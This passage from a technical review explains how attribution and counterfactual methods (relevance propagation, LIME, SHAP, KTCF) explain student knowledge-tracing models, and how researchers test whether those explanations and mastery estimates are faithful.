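| 3 | Area of a rectangle | wrong | −0.05 |
| 4 | Area of a rectangle | right | 0.09 |
| 5 | Subtraction | wrong | −0.20 |
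| 6 | Subtraction | right | 0.50 |
| 7 | Subtraction | right | 0.58 |

Right answers have positive scores and wrong ones negative scores. The two right answers on subtraction count most, addition counts for less, and the geometry questions hardly count. These scores could mean that the network responds to related concepts, as Lu and colleagues reasonably infer. But the subtraction questions are also the three most recent, so the scores could also come from a network that mainly follows recent answers.

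The scores add up to 1.24, not 0.746, so they are not percentage points. The −0.20 for question 5 does not mean that the prediction would have been 0.20 higher without it. Measuring that effect requires removing the question from the history and running the network again.

### Fitting a simple model around one student

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) runs the trained model many times and needs no access to its weights. Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) used it in *Evaluating the Explainers* on networks that predicted whether students would pass an online course from 42 weekly measures of their behaviour, such as time spent on videos. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one student's record and gets the network's prediction for each. It then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to those predictions, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and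 uses the simple model's weights as the explanation.

A program can shift the minutes spent on videos by a small amount, but a mark is either right or wrong. For answer histories, the closest equivalent is to flip or delete answers. Suppose a student has answered two fractions exercises correctly, and a network makes these predictions for her next one:

| History fed to the network | Predicted chance of a right answer |
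|---|---|
| Both right (her real history) | 0.80 |
| First wrong, second right | 0.78 |
| First right, second wrong | 0.75 |
| Both wrong | 0.30 |

The network's prediction is nearly as high after one right answer as after two. A weighted sum cannot represent this, so LIME's scores depend on how it weights the four histories. If all four count equally, the first answer scores 0.24 and the second 0.27. If each flipped answer reduces a history's weight by a factor of ten, the scores are only 0.06 and 0.09. Both pairs of scores describe the network correctly. The larger scores give equal weight to the history in which the student failed both exercises, while the smaller ones mainly reflect histories close to the real one, where one right answer makes up for the loss of the other. But a teacher would conclude from 0.24 that the first answer was important and from 0.06 that it hardly mattered.

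### Averaging each answer's contribution

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the credit by a rule from game theory. It adds the student's answers one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages the changes over every possible order. If an answer that has not yet been added counts as wrong, the calculation for the fractions student starts from 0.30:

| Order | Gain from the first answer | Gain from the second answer |
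|---|---|---|
| First answer, then second | 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45 | 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 |
| Second answer, then first | 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 | 0.78 − 0.30 = 0.48 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.235 | 0.265 |

The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between the prediction of 0.80 and the starting point of 0.30. Shapley values always add up this way, which makes them easier to read than the relevance scores for the subtraction question.

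Shapley values still depend on how the program treats a missing answer. Suppose it deletes missing answers instead of marking them wrong. The network predicts 0.60 for a student with no history, 0.70 with only the first answer and 0.72 with only the second. The Shapley values are now 0.09 and 0.11, less than half as large as before. The network, the student and the prediction have not changed, but the calculation now compares her with someone who has not started instead of someone who answered both questions wrong.

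An exact calculation requires a prediction for every subset of the answers. With 50 past answers there are about a million billion subsets, so programs approximate the result. KernelSHAP, one of the versions that Swamy and colleagues used, keeps a random selection of the student's measures and replaces the rest with values from other students. Deep SHAP works backwards through the network, as relevance propagation does, but starts from the difference between the predictions for the student and for a reference history. Bai and colleagues describe a version for knowledge tracing that repeats this with several reference histories, so the choice of histories affects the scores.

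For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly. Padi and colleagues used it on a model of up to 300 trees that predicts a student's next answer from 13 named measures, such as recent accuracy and the difficulty of the exercise. TreeSHAP can treat a missing measure in two ways, which can give different values when measures are correlated, as a student's accuracy on the current concept and overall accuracy usually are.

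Suppose a model predicts 0.9 for students with high accuracy on the current concept and 0.3 for those with low accuracy, regardless of their overall accuracy. Half the students have high accuracy on the current concept, half have high overall accuracy, and four in five of those who are high on one measure are also high on the other. The average prediction is 0.6. The prediction to be explained is for a student who is high on both.

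If the program replaces a missing measure with values from random students, overall accuracy gets 0 and accuracy on the concept gets 0.30. If it averages over students who match her on the known measure, overall accuracy gets 0.09 and accuracy on the concept gets 0.21. The second calculation gives credit to overall accuracy, which the model never uses, because students with high overall accuracy are more likely to have high accuracy on the concept. Padi and colleagues describe the choice as one between being true to the model and being true to the data. An auditor who wants to know what produced a score needs the first calculation, which is true to the model.

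Attribution bars of nearly the same length can represent different changes in probability when they are measured in log-odds, the scale the model uses before converting its output into a probability. Padi and colleagues use this scale for a student with a predicted chance of 0.108, whose largest attributions are −1.254 for recent accuracy and −1.221 for accuracy on the current skill. Removing the −1.254 would raise the prediction by 19 percentage points, from 11% to about 30%. For a strong student at 96%, an easy exercise has an attribution of +1.245, and removing it would lower the prediction by only 8 points, to 88%.

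The weaker student's two attributions also largely repeat each other. She got all 21 of her test questions wrong, which lowers both her recent accuracy and her accuracy on the skill. A teacher might mistakenly count this as two separate reasons for concern.

### Histories that no student would produce

Every method has to assume something about the answers it removes or alters:

| Method | What happens to the history | What one has to assume |
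|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | It stays as it is | An input's share of a sum measures its influence, and gates deserve no credit |
| LIME | Answers are flipped or deleted, or measures shifted | A simple model fits the predictions for nearby histories |
| SHAP | Stand-in values replace some answers or measures | The stand-ins are a fair way to represent not knowing them |
| Counterfactual search | Some answers change and the rest stay | The rest of the history could have stayed the same |

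Some altered histories could never occur. Every completed ASSISTments assignment ends with three right answers in a row. If a program changes the second of these to wrong, the record shows an assignment that ended after right, wrong, right, which the software would not have allowed. In a tutoring system that adapts to the student, a wrong answer on exercise 4 might have led to an easier exercise 5, but the altered history still contains the original exercise 5.

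Summary measures can contradict each other in the same way. For a student with ten past answers, overall accuracy and accuracy over the last ten are equal. If KernelSHAP replaces one of them with another student's value, the network may receive an overall accuracy of 0.9 and a recent accuracy of 0.2, which is impossible for that student.

The network will return a prediction for such inputs, but its training does not determine what that prediction should be. Two networks that make the same predictions for every real history can therefore give different attributions, just as the two toy networks for EKT gave different mastery estimates. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) uses accumulated local effects, which avoid much of this problem. This method changes a measure only within a narrow range and averages the effect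 over students whose real values lie in that range. In the paper's illustration, a student's chance of enrolling in college is 0.31 = 0.23 + 0.09 − 0.02 + 0.01, where 0.23 is the average, 0.09 is the effect of strong mathematics results, −0.02 is the effect of low family income, and 0.01 is a remainder that the method leaves unexplained. The approach suits numerical measures better than lists of right and wrong answers, because an answer marked only right or wrong cannot be changed by a small amount.

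### Searching for a history that would change the prediction

For the student with two right answers on fractions, the prediction falls below 0.5 only if both answers are changed to wrong. A counterfactual explanation would therefore include both answers, although changing either one alone barely changes the prediction.

*KTCF*, published in January 2026, applies the idea to students who are predicted to fail an exercise. It looks for past wrong answers that, had they been right, would have led the model to predict success. The search tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

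loss = −log(p) + 0.1 × (number of changed answers) + 0.001 × (total distance from the target concept)

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success with the changed history. The distance counts the links between each changed concept and the target on a map of 1,175 mathematics concepts. For example, four changes with a total distance of 12 that raise p to 0.6 give a loss of 0.51 + 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.92. Ten changes with a total distance of 30 that raise p to 0.9 give 0.11 + 1.00 + 0.03 = 1.14. The search should choose the first set, which has the lower loss because it reaches a predicted success with fewer changes and a shorter total distance.

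The program starts from a randomly altered copy of the student's marks, treats them as continuous numbers, and adjusts them step by step for up to 200 rounds. After each round it restores every answer that was originally right, and it never changes the exercises or their order, so it can only change wrong answers to right ones. It is unclear how the search handles the count of changed answers, which gives it no slope to follow. The program presumably uses a smooth substitute that the published formulas leave out.

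*KTCF* compares its counterfactual search with two general-purpose methods, Wachter and DiCE. Wachter is an early counterfactual search, and DiCE produces several different counterfactuals for each case. The main test used deep knowledge tracing and 200 histories from students who got more than 45% of their answers wrong.

| Method | Predictions turned into success | Average number of answers changed | Changes from right to wrong |
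|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 72.5% | 67.4 | 40.5 |
| DiCE | 88.0% | 75.6 | 35.3 |
| KTCF | 93.0% | 49.8 | 0 |

The rule that restores right answers guarantees the zero in the last column, so it is not a finding. *KTCF* calls the success rate in the first column "validity", but this rate measures only how often the model's prediction passed 0.5. The search could reach nearly the same rate by marking every answer right, so the number of changes matters more. Fifty changes are a quarter of a typical history in this test. A student with 90 wrong answers would have had to get more than half of them right. On the full test data, which includes stronger students, the average was about 21 changes.

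The program then turns the changed answers into a study plan. It lists the concepts involved and adds the target. Starting from the target, it moves repeatedly to the nearest unvisited concept on the map, then reverses the route so that the target comes last. One student's target was finding the number of terms in an arithmetic sequence, and the plan had four steps before it: multiples of two quantities, repeating arrangements, cycles, and "variation questions".

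The plan looks more manageable than a typical one because the four published examples involve only 5 to 13 changed answers, far fewer than either average. *KTCF* also uses the length of the route as a measure of study burden, but the number of links between two concepts does not show how long they take to learn. The map also does not record which of two linked concepts a student should learn first, so the plan may put an advanced topic before a basic one.

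The larger problem is inferring from the model's changed prediction that the student would succeed. *KTCF* describes its explanations as causal, which is true of the model, because giving it the changed history changes its prediction. But the student cannot change her old answers. She can only practise now, which adds new answers to the end of her record, and the search did not test histories extended in this way.

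New practice might also change the prediction for a skill without changing the student's ability in it. Suppose strong students get both calendar cycles and leap years right, and weak students get both wrong. The network will learn that success on one predicts success on the other. The search may then recommend calendar cycles to a student who struggles with leap years. If she practices calendar cycles until she gets them right, the network will raise its prediction for leap years whether or not the practice taught her anything about them.

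According to Ding and Larson, deep knowledge tracing probably tracks general ability rather than separate concepts. If so, turning 50 wrong answers into right ones might reverse a prediction whatever the questions were about. Researchers could check this by flipping the same number of wrong answers at random, but *KTCF* does not report such a check. To find out whether the recommended practice helps students, researchers would have to assign it to some of them at random and give the others different practice of the same length. *KTCF* leaves studies with students to future work.

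### Explanations written by language models

Few teachers want to read attributions as a table of log-odds, so developers now use language models to turn them into prose. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) does this for predictions of how students will do in online courses. Its checks include whether the text uses the prediction correctly and relies only on the explanation method's results.

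A written explanation can be wrong even when the attributions it describes are right. In a loan example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a language model wrote that a borrower's age, income and plan to start a business all raised the risk, although the attributions it was given showed that all three lowered it. Only one of the explanation's four checkable statements was correct, but it reads well and gives the right overall level of risk.

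*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) measured such errors across several language models and datasets, including credit and staffing decisions. Every model copied at least 90% of the input values correctly. The models made more mistakes with directions, and two small models got only 71–76% of them right. In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Some of these points, such as having no checking account, sound bad even though they counted in the person's favour. The same error can occur with student data. Even if a student-performance model has learned that students who ask for hints tend to do better on the next exercise, a language model may list the hints among the reasons for a predicted failure.

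Software can catch many of these errors, because the correct values are in the attribution table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) has one language model extract each feature's rank, direction and value from the text. A program then compares them with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back for correction. This makes the text match the table, but if the table misrepresents the predictor, the corrected text will too.

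Pan and colleagues show that an explanation can pass an automatic audit and still be far from the truth. They started with a statistical model that estimates how much advanced mathematics courses would raise a student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college. They then trained a small language model to reproduce its estimates, explanations and recommendations. The audit checked that the numbers in each explanation added up and matched the language model's own breakdown. It passed 98.8% of the explanations for 1,834 test students.

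The original model had advised against the courses for 34 of these students. The language model recommended the courses to everyone, including those 34. Its estimates correlated only moderately with the original model's, at 0.71, although the two models had the same most important factor for 81% of students.

Pan and colleagues repeated the exercise with simulated students, for whom they knew the true effects. When the language model learned from a realistic statistical model, about a quarter of the characteristics it cited had no influence on how much a student benefited, yet 99.8% of its explanations passed the audit. Most of these mistakes came from the statistical model, and the language model repeated them in confident prose. A school that buys such a system therefore needs to check the statistical model as well as the explanations.

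Language models can also make predictions and then explain them. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) gave a language model 20 small prediction tasks and asked it to state the rule it had used. Its predictions largely fitted the data in 10 of the tasks, but in 4 of those the stated rule did not. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a language model's explanation of one decision helps other models predict what it will do in similar cases. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the other models' wrong guesses. That result applies to language models explaining their own decisions, but in most student software a separate network makes the prediction, and the language model's only information about it is the attribution table.

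## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Relevance propagation, LIME and SHAP can give the same past answer different scores, and there are no known correct scores to compare them with. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call this a paradox because judging an explanation requires exact knowledge of how the model behaves, but people ask for explanations because they lack that knowledge. Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks.

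| Check | What researchers do | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with expectation | Compare the scores with what a teacher would expect | The explanation is plausible |
| Deletion | Remove the highest-scored inputs and run the same model again | Those inputs affect this model's predictions |
| Deletion with retraining | Remove the highest-scored inputs from all the data and train a new model | Those inputs carry information that the remaining ones cannot replace |
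| Agreement between methods | Explain the same predictions in several ways | The explanation does not depend on one method's assumptions |

### Agreement with expectation

Lu and colleagues tested whether relevance propagation matches what a teacher would expect, which is that right answers raise a prediction and wrong answers lower it. They took 48,673 sequences of 15 answers from the 2009–10 ASSISTments data and had a deep knowledge tracing model predict the last answer in each from the first 14. The sequences must overlap, because the dataset has 325,637 answers and 48,673 separate sequences would contain about 730,000.

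The network correctly predicted whether the student would get the last answer right in 34,311 sequences, including 25,005 predictions of success and 9,306 of failure. For each of these sequences, Lu and colleagues counted how many of the 14 earlier answers had a relevance score with the expected sign. In most sequences, at least 90% of the signs matched, meaning at least 13 of the 14.

Matching signs are evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. A program that scored every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1 would match every sign without using the network at all. A faithful explanation would sometimes fail the test, because when a right answer lowers a prediction, as in Ding and Larson's example, its correct score is negative and the test counts that as a mistake. The test can still catch gross errors, since signs that matched no more often than chance would mean that something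 was badly wrong with the method or the network.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Large Dataset Matter?*, repeated the test on ASSISTments and on EdNet, which has 93 million answers from 442,030 students. At least 90% of the signs matched in nearly 80% of the ASSISTments sequences but in only about half of the EdNet sequences. They concluded that the method works less well on the larger dataset. But the network trained on EdNet may have responded to more answers in unexpected ways, in which case the mismatched signs would describe it accurately.

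Swamy and colleagues checked explanations against the structure of a ten-week course on digital signal processing, in which week 5 builds on weeks 3 and 4, and week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6. They trained networks to predict whether a student would do better than average on the assignment for week 5 or week 9, then checked whether the explanations gave weight to behaviour in the prerequisite weeks.

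All three methods Swamy and colleagues tried gave some weight to week 4, a prerequisite, when explaining week 5. But week 4 is also the week just before, so a network that only followed recent behaviour would produce the same pattern. Week 9 is a better test because prerequisite weeks 5 and 6 do not immediately precede it, and there the evidence was weaker. LIME favoured week 9 itself and the two weeks before it, while the other methods gave only modest weight to weeks 5 and 6. Either the methods missed the prerequisites or the network never used them. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, since their network's inputs recorded how students studied, not how well they did.

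### Deletion

A deletion test checks an explanation against the network's own output. Researchers remove the answers with the highest explanation scores, run the network again, and see whether its prediction changes more than it does when they remove answers at random.

For correct predictions of success, Lu and colleagues removed the answers with the highest relevance first, and for correct predictions of failure, those with the lowest. Accuracy on these sequences started at 100% and fell as predictions flipped, faster than when answers were removed in random order. On sequences that the network had predicted wrongly, accuracy rose from zero, again faster than with random deletions. With only two possible outcomes, flipping a wrong prediction always makes it correct, so this rise does not mean that the network got better.

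These results are better evidence than the matching signs, but random deletion is a weak baseline. Suppose a network only counts answers and predicts success with probability σ(0.5 × (right answers − wrong answers)). A student with eight right answers and six wrong ones gets 73%. Removing any three of the right answers lowers this to 38%. Removing three answers at random lowers it to 67% on average and flips the prediction only if all three are right answers, which happens about 15% of the time.

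All eight right answers count equally in this network. An explanation that ranked them in an arbitrary order would still easily beat random deletion, as long as it put them above the wrong answers. Since most of the relevance scores have the expected sign, much of their advantage could come from whether each answer was marked right or wrong. A stricter test would compare deletion by relevance score with deleting right answers at random, or deleting the most recent right answers first. Lu and colleagues report only a comparison with deleting answers at random, regardless of whether they were right.

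In the 2021 experiments, deleting answers also had less effect when the history was longer. Lu and colleagues compared EdNet sequences of 15, 50, 100 and 200 answers, and concluded that relevance propagation is worse at finding the important answers in long sequences. But ten deletions remove 71% of a 14-answer history and only 5% of a 199-answer one, so they would have less effect on the longer history even if the explanation identified the important answers perfectly. Deleting the same share of each history would be a fairer comparison.

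Some newer methods use deletion to produce the explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Priority Guided Explanation for Knowledge Tracing with Dual Ranking and Similarity Consistency*, adjust the score of each past answer until removing higher-scored answers changes the prediction more than removing lower-scored ones. They report better explanations than those from seven other methods, across four student models and two ASSISTments datasets. A deletion test is not an independent check on such a method, because the method was optimised for a very similar test.

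Li and colleagues also use a rule that pushes answers on similar concepts towards similar scores, which makes the explanation look more sensible to a teacher. But if the network treats two fractions exercises very differently, the rule hides that difference, which the teacher might need to know about.

### Deletion with retraining

Deleting inputs can lower a network's accuracy both by removing information and by making the inputs look unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than lost information.

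In a test called remove and retrain, researchers delete from every example the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, train a model from scratch, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions.

Hooker and colleagues tried the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the 12 useless inputs first. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

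However, the explanation described the original model, not the new one. Suppose the original model relies entirely on a student's accuracy on the current concept, and overall accuracy carries almost the same information. A faithful explanation ranks accuracy on the concept first. After researchers delete that feature, the new model learns to use overall accuracy and predicts nearly as well, so the faithful explanation appears to have failed.

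Cai and colleagues identify another fault, which affects explanations with positive and negative scores. In a student model, researchers would delete the answers that counted towards success for each student who succeeded, leaving mostly wrong answers. For each student who failed, they would delete the answers that counted towards failure, leaving mostly right ones. The new model could then learn the reversed rule that students with mostly wrong answers succeeded. It would predict well, and the explanation would look bad because it had correctly identified which answers to delete.

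Cai and colleagues suspect that this fault helps explain why several popular methods did no better than random in the original experiments on photographs. They recommend keeping the highest-ranked inputs and deleting the rest, or ranking inputs by the absolute value of their scores. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), some methods do well when researchers remove the most important inputs first but badly when they remove the least important first.

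Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but notes that every point on the curve requires a full training run, so researchers have applied it mostly at small scale. Cai and colleagues made the test about 100 times faster by adjusting only the network's last layer on a tenth of the data. Because the other layers stay the same, the tested network is also closer to the original.

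### Agreement between methods

Bai and colleagues applied relevance propagation, LIME and SHAP to one deep knowledge tracing model and compared the resulting importance scores for two students, each with 25 answers. Relevance propagation scores changed smoothly from one answer to the next, LIME spread importance more evenly, and SHAP concentrated it on the current questions.

Bai and colleagues also deleted up to ten answers in the order ranked by LIME, in the order ranked by relevance propagation, and in random order. LIME's order lowered the network's output fastest, while the relevance order took effect mainly after the fourth deletion. The size of these differences is unclear because some of the reported gaps are between 1 and 2, and two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The deletion test did not include SHAP. Bai and colleagues leave open which method is closest to the truth,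 and results from two students are not enough to decide.

In a much larger comparison, Swamy and colleagues trained a recurrent network for each of five online courses from a Swiss university, using data from 19,805 students. They explained only 100 predictions per course, half for students who passed and half for students who failed, because some methods took 30 minutes per prediction.

They used five explainers: LIME, two versions of SHAP (KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP), DiCE, and the contrastive explanation method, which looks for features that must stay absent for the prediction to hold. They ignored whether a score was positive or negative and scaled its size to between 0 and 1. They then compared the methods in three ways:

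- Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two methods rank the features. It is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones.
- Jensen–Shannon distance compares how two methods divide importance among the features. It is 0 if they divide it identically.
- Principal component analysis reduces each long list of scores to a point on a chart, so that similar explanations lie close together.

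Rank correlation and Jensen–Shannon distance can disagree about how similar two explanations are. Suppose one method divides importance among three features as 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and another divides it as 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is the same, but the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.46 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. A teacher would read the first explanation as giving a single reason and the second as giving three.

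On the chart, the explanations clustered by method rather than by course. Changing the explainer changed the explanation more than changing the course did, even though each course had its own network and students. The two versions of SHAP were close together, as expected from their similar calculations, and DiCE was fairly close to them. LIME was far from all the others because it put nearly all the importance on a few features, and in the signal-processing course it gave the early weeks no importance. The contrastive method was also separate from the others, and gave weight to behaviour in the first week.

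These results give good reason not to treat one explainer's output as the reason for a prediction. They do not show that any explainer is wrong, because the explainers measure different things. For example, the features that would flip a prediction if changed need not be those that contribute most to it. The comparison between courses is also limited because all five networks had the same design and used the same 42 weekly measures, so the networks may have been more alike than the courses were. Swamy and colleagues suggest testing which explainers recover the true feature importances of simple models, where researchers can read those importances directly.

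Agreement between explanation methods means more when the methods work differently. *XALIGN* (2026) found similar patterns across several explainers on credit data. It treats this as evidence that the explanation is not an artifact of one technique, but not as proof that the model learned a correct or causal relationship. A vendor can deliberately build a model for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations, so a school should not rely on these methods alone to audit a product.

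### Stability and removal on tutoring data

Padi and colleagues combined several of these checks in their September 2026 paper. Their 13-measure model uses boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They tested it on 2.57 million answers from the 2012–13 ASSISTments data and 241,212 from the 2009–10 data.

They first checked stability. They trained the model 15 times, using five selections of students with each of three random seeds, and ranked the measures by the average size of their TreeSHAP attributions. They then compared the rankings across selections, seeds and the two ways of treating a missing measure. The rank correlations were between 0.989 and 1.000. With 13 measures, a correlation of 0.989 corresponds to two pairs of adjacent measures swapping ranks.

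The 15 runs are not fully independent. Padi and colleagues number the selections by adding the run's index to the seed, which produces only seven different selections, and any two of these share about 70% of their training students. Still, runs with the same seed always use different selections, and the average correlations between them were at least 0.992, so the overall ranking is stable for ASSISTments students.

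A stable ranking can be consistently wrong, so they also removed the top measures and retrained the model. They compared TreeSHAP with random removal and with two simpler rankings, split gain and permutation importance. Split gain adds up how much each measure improved the trees during training. Permutation importance shuffles a measure's values and records how much worse the predictions become. On the 2012–13 data, the full model had an AUC of 0.777. A lower AUC after removal means the ranking had placed more important measures at the top.

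| Measures removed | AUC, TreeSHAP ranking | AUC, split gain | AUC, permutation | AUC, random removal (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

Removing TreeSHAP's top five measures cut the AUC to 0.647, while removing five random measures left it at 0.750. On the 2009–10 data, the figures were 0.693 and 0.762. The simpler rankings did about as well, so the test supports those rankings too and gives little reason to prefer Shapley values. This test avoids the problem with signs because Padi and colleagues ranked measures by size, ignoring sign, and removed the same ones for every student.

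The large drop between three and five removals probably occurred because some of the measures overlap. The top four include accuracy on the current concept, overall accuracy and recent accuracy. After three removals the model still had recent accuracy, which could substitute for the other two, but the fourth removal took it away.

Attributions can also make a measure look more important than the removal test does. The average attributions of the two measures of time since earlier practice added up to about a quarter of the total for the two difficulty measures. Removing the time measures and retraining the model lowered the AUC by only 0.004, compared with 0.056 for the difficulty measures. A school deciding which data to collect would learn more from the removal test.

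### How duplicated rows produced a false finding

An earlier version of the paper reported that recency and spacing of practice dominated predictions on the 2009–10 data but not on the 2012–13 data. Padi and colleagues withdrew this finding after discovering that the older file was faulty.

They had used the uncorrected file, in which 176,103 of the 459,208 rows labelled with a concept were repeated copies of answers to exercises with several concepts. The copies sit next to each other, so when the program calculated recent accuracy for a repeated copy, it included the mark the model was supposed to predict. Recent accuracy alone predicted the mark with an AUC of 0.965 on repeated copies, compared with 0.674 on first copies.

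Removing the duplicates reduced the average attribution of recent accuracy from 1.384 to 0.213 and moved the measure from first place to fifth. Exercise difficulty then ranked first on both datasets, and the contrast between them disappeared. Padi and colleagues had also grouped recent accuracy under "recency and spacing", although it measures how well a student has been doing, not how practice is spread over time. Because of this grouping, the effect of the duplicates looked like evidence for spaced review, and they withdrew that recommendation too.

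The original explanation was probably faithful, since the model did rely heavily on recent accuracy. But it was useless for teaching because the model had learned from a duplicated row rather than anything about how students learn. Faithfulness tests alone cannot rule out this kind of data error.

A removal test did help expose a different fault. At one stage, the program calculated a concept's difficulty for each training answer from all the other answers on that concept. Suppose students got seven of ten answers right. For a right answer, the other nine include six right ones, or 67%. For a wrong answer, they include seven, or 78%. The model could therefore infer the mark from the difficulty value during training, but not for new students. The AUC fell from about 0.77 to 0.63, while concept difficulty rose to 36% of the total attribution. Padi and colleagues then changed the calculation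 so that an answer's own mark no longer affected its difficulty value.

### Matching the information

The earlier version claimed that boosted trees beat deep networks by 7.7 to 9.7 percentage points of AUC. Padi and colleagues withdrew this claim too, after comparing models that received the same information.

| Model | Information | AUC, 2012–13 | AUC, 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | Concepts and marks | 0.700 | 0.720 |
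| Boosted trees | Measures calculated from concepts and marks | 0.697 | 0.717 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | Concepts, marks and all 13 measures | 0.708 | 0.723 |
| Logistic regression | All 13 measures | 0.756 | 0.754 |
| Boosted trees | All measures except current response time | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| Boosted trees | All 13 measures | 0.777 | 0.786 |

The trees and the deep network performed nearly equally when given only concepts and marks, so most of the trees' apparent advantage came from the 13 extra measures. The deep network gained little from these measures, but Padi and colleagues added them in a simple way and did not tune any model. A better-designed network might use them more effectively.

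The current response time is unknown until the student has answered, so tutoring software could not use it to choose the next exercise. Leaving it out reduced accuracy only slightly, and difficulty and past accuracy remained the most important measures. Logistic regression came within about 0.03 of the full trees, and anyone can read its weights directly. It may suit many schools better than a slightly more accurate model that needs TreeSHAP to explain it.

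### From the average to one student

The explanations in this study describe boosted trees, not a deep network. One cannot assume they also apply to a deep model that predicts equally well, because models of different types can use the inputs differently and still make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same explanation method to models whose predictions agree, and finds that the type of model causes much of the remaining disagreement between their attributions. A vendor that sells a deep network would have to repeat the tests on it.

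A feature's average attribution can also stay the same across training runs while the explanations for individual students change. Suppose recent accuracy has attributions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for three students in one run, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the next. The average is 0.5 both times, so the overall ranking does not change. But the first student's teacher would see recent accuracy as the main reason in one run and as a minor one in the other.

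Retraining tests do not fill this gap. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, points out that these tests compare explanation methods across a dataset and do not directly assess the explanation of a particular case. Researchers could train models on many different samples of other students, explain each model's prediction for the same student, and report how often the top reason changes. Padi and colleagues did not run such a test, but they describe it as the most consequential work left to do, because teachers would see explanations of individual students and not the overall ranking.

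## Testing whether a mastery estimate reflects the student

A mastery estimate can be wrong about the student even if it describes the model accurately and stays the same each time researchers retrain the model. Most researchers check only how well the model predicts the student's next answer, because student records don't include mastery itself.

Other things besides mastery also predict whether a student will answer correctly. Suppose half the questions in a product are easy, so that every student has a 90% chance of getting them right, and half are hard, with a chance of 30%. A program that uses only the identity of the next question, and nothing about the student, would have an AUC of 0.81. If students who are good at fractions are usually good at slopes, a single number for each student's general ability also improves the predictions, but it can't show which topic the student needs to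 practise. *Predicting Students' Future Success* adds engagement as another predictor. If two models measure ability equally well, the one that also infers engagement will do better at knowledge tracing.

### General ability in place of separate concepts

Ding and Larson tested a deep knowledge tracing network with two imaginary students, one who answered questions on a single concept correctly and one who got everything wrong. The first student's right answers raised the predictions for most other concepts. For each student, the network ended up in nearly the same state whichever concept she practised. In real students' records, most predictions rose together after a right answer and fell together after a wrong one. Some of this is reasonable because concepts are related. But if all the estimates move together, a teacher learns little more from a chart of 100 concepts than from one number.

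Ding and Larson also compared the fully trained network with the one whose recurrent part they had left untrained. In another experiment, they rearranged each student's record, spreading out the answers on each concept but keeping them in their original order. Bayesian knowledge tracing would give the same estimates after this rearrangement because it handles each concept separately. The scores are AUCs.

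| Data | Fully trained network | Recurrent part untrained | Record rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009–10 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| ASSISTments 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| EdNet | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Training the recurrent part of the network, which should represent how knowledge changes with practice, added only 0.02 to 0.03 to the AUC. A good AUC is therefore poor evidence that the network has modelled learning. The results on the rearranged records suggest that the network also relies on a student's most recent answers, whatever concept they were on. A student who has just got three questions on one concept wrong will probably get a low prediction on the next concept, even if it is new to her.

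The starting score of 0.82 on the 2009–10 data is well above the corrected *pyKT* figure of about 0.74, so part of the large drop may come from separating rows that belonged to the same exercise. On EdNet, where Ding and Larson gave each combination of concepts its own label, the drop was only 0.02.

### Estimates that move the wrong way

*Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization* (Yeung and Yeung, 2018) describes a student who got a question on ordering decimals wrong. The network then raised its prediction of her chance of answering correctly on that concept. Its other predictions for her rose and fell from one answer to the next, as though she kept learning and unlearning the material.

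They trace the first fault to training, which corrects only the network's prediction of the student's next answer. If students who fail at ordering decimals usually try ordering fractions next and fail at that too, the network learns to lower its prediction for fractions, but training doesn't require it to lower its prediction for decimals.

The rise in the decimals estimate makes no sense, because ordering decimals and ordering fractions seem to develop together. Yeung and Yeung found that students who got a decimals question wrong and then met a fractions question got the fractions question wrong 82% of the time. In the opposite order, the figure was 80%. One could defend the network by arguing that ordering decimals is a prerequisite for ordering fractions, but then failing on decimals should predict failing on fractions much more strongly than the reverse.

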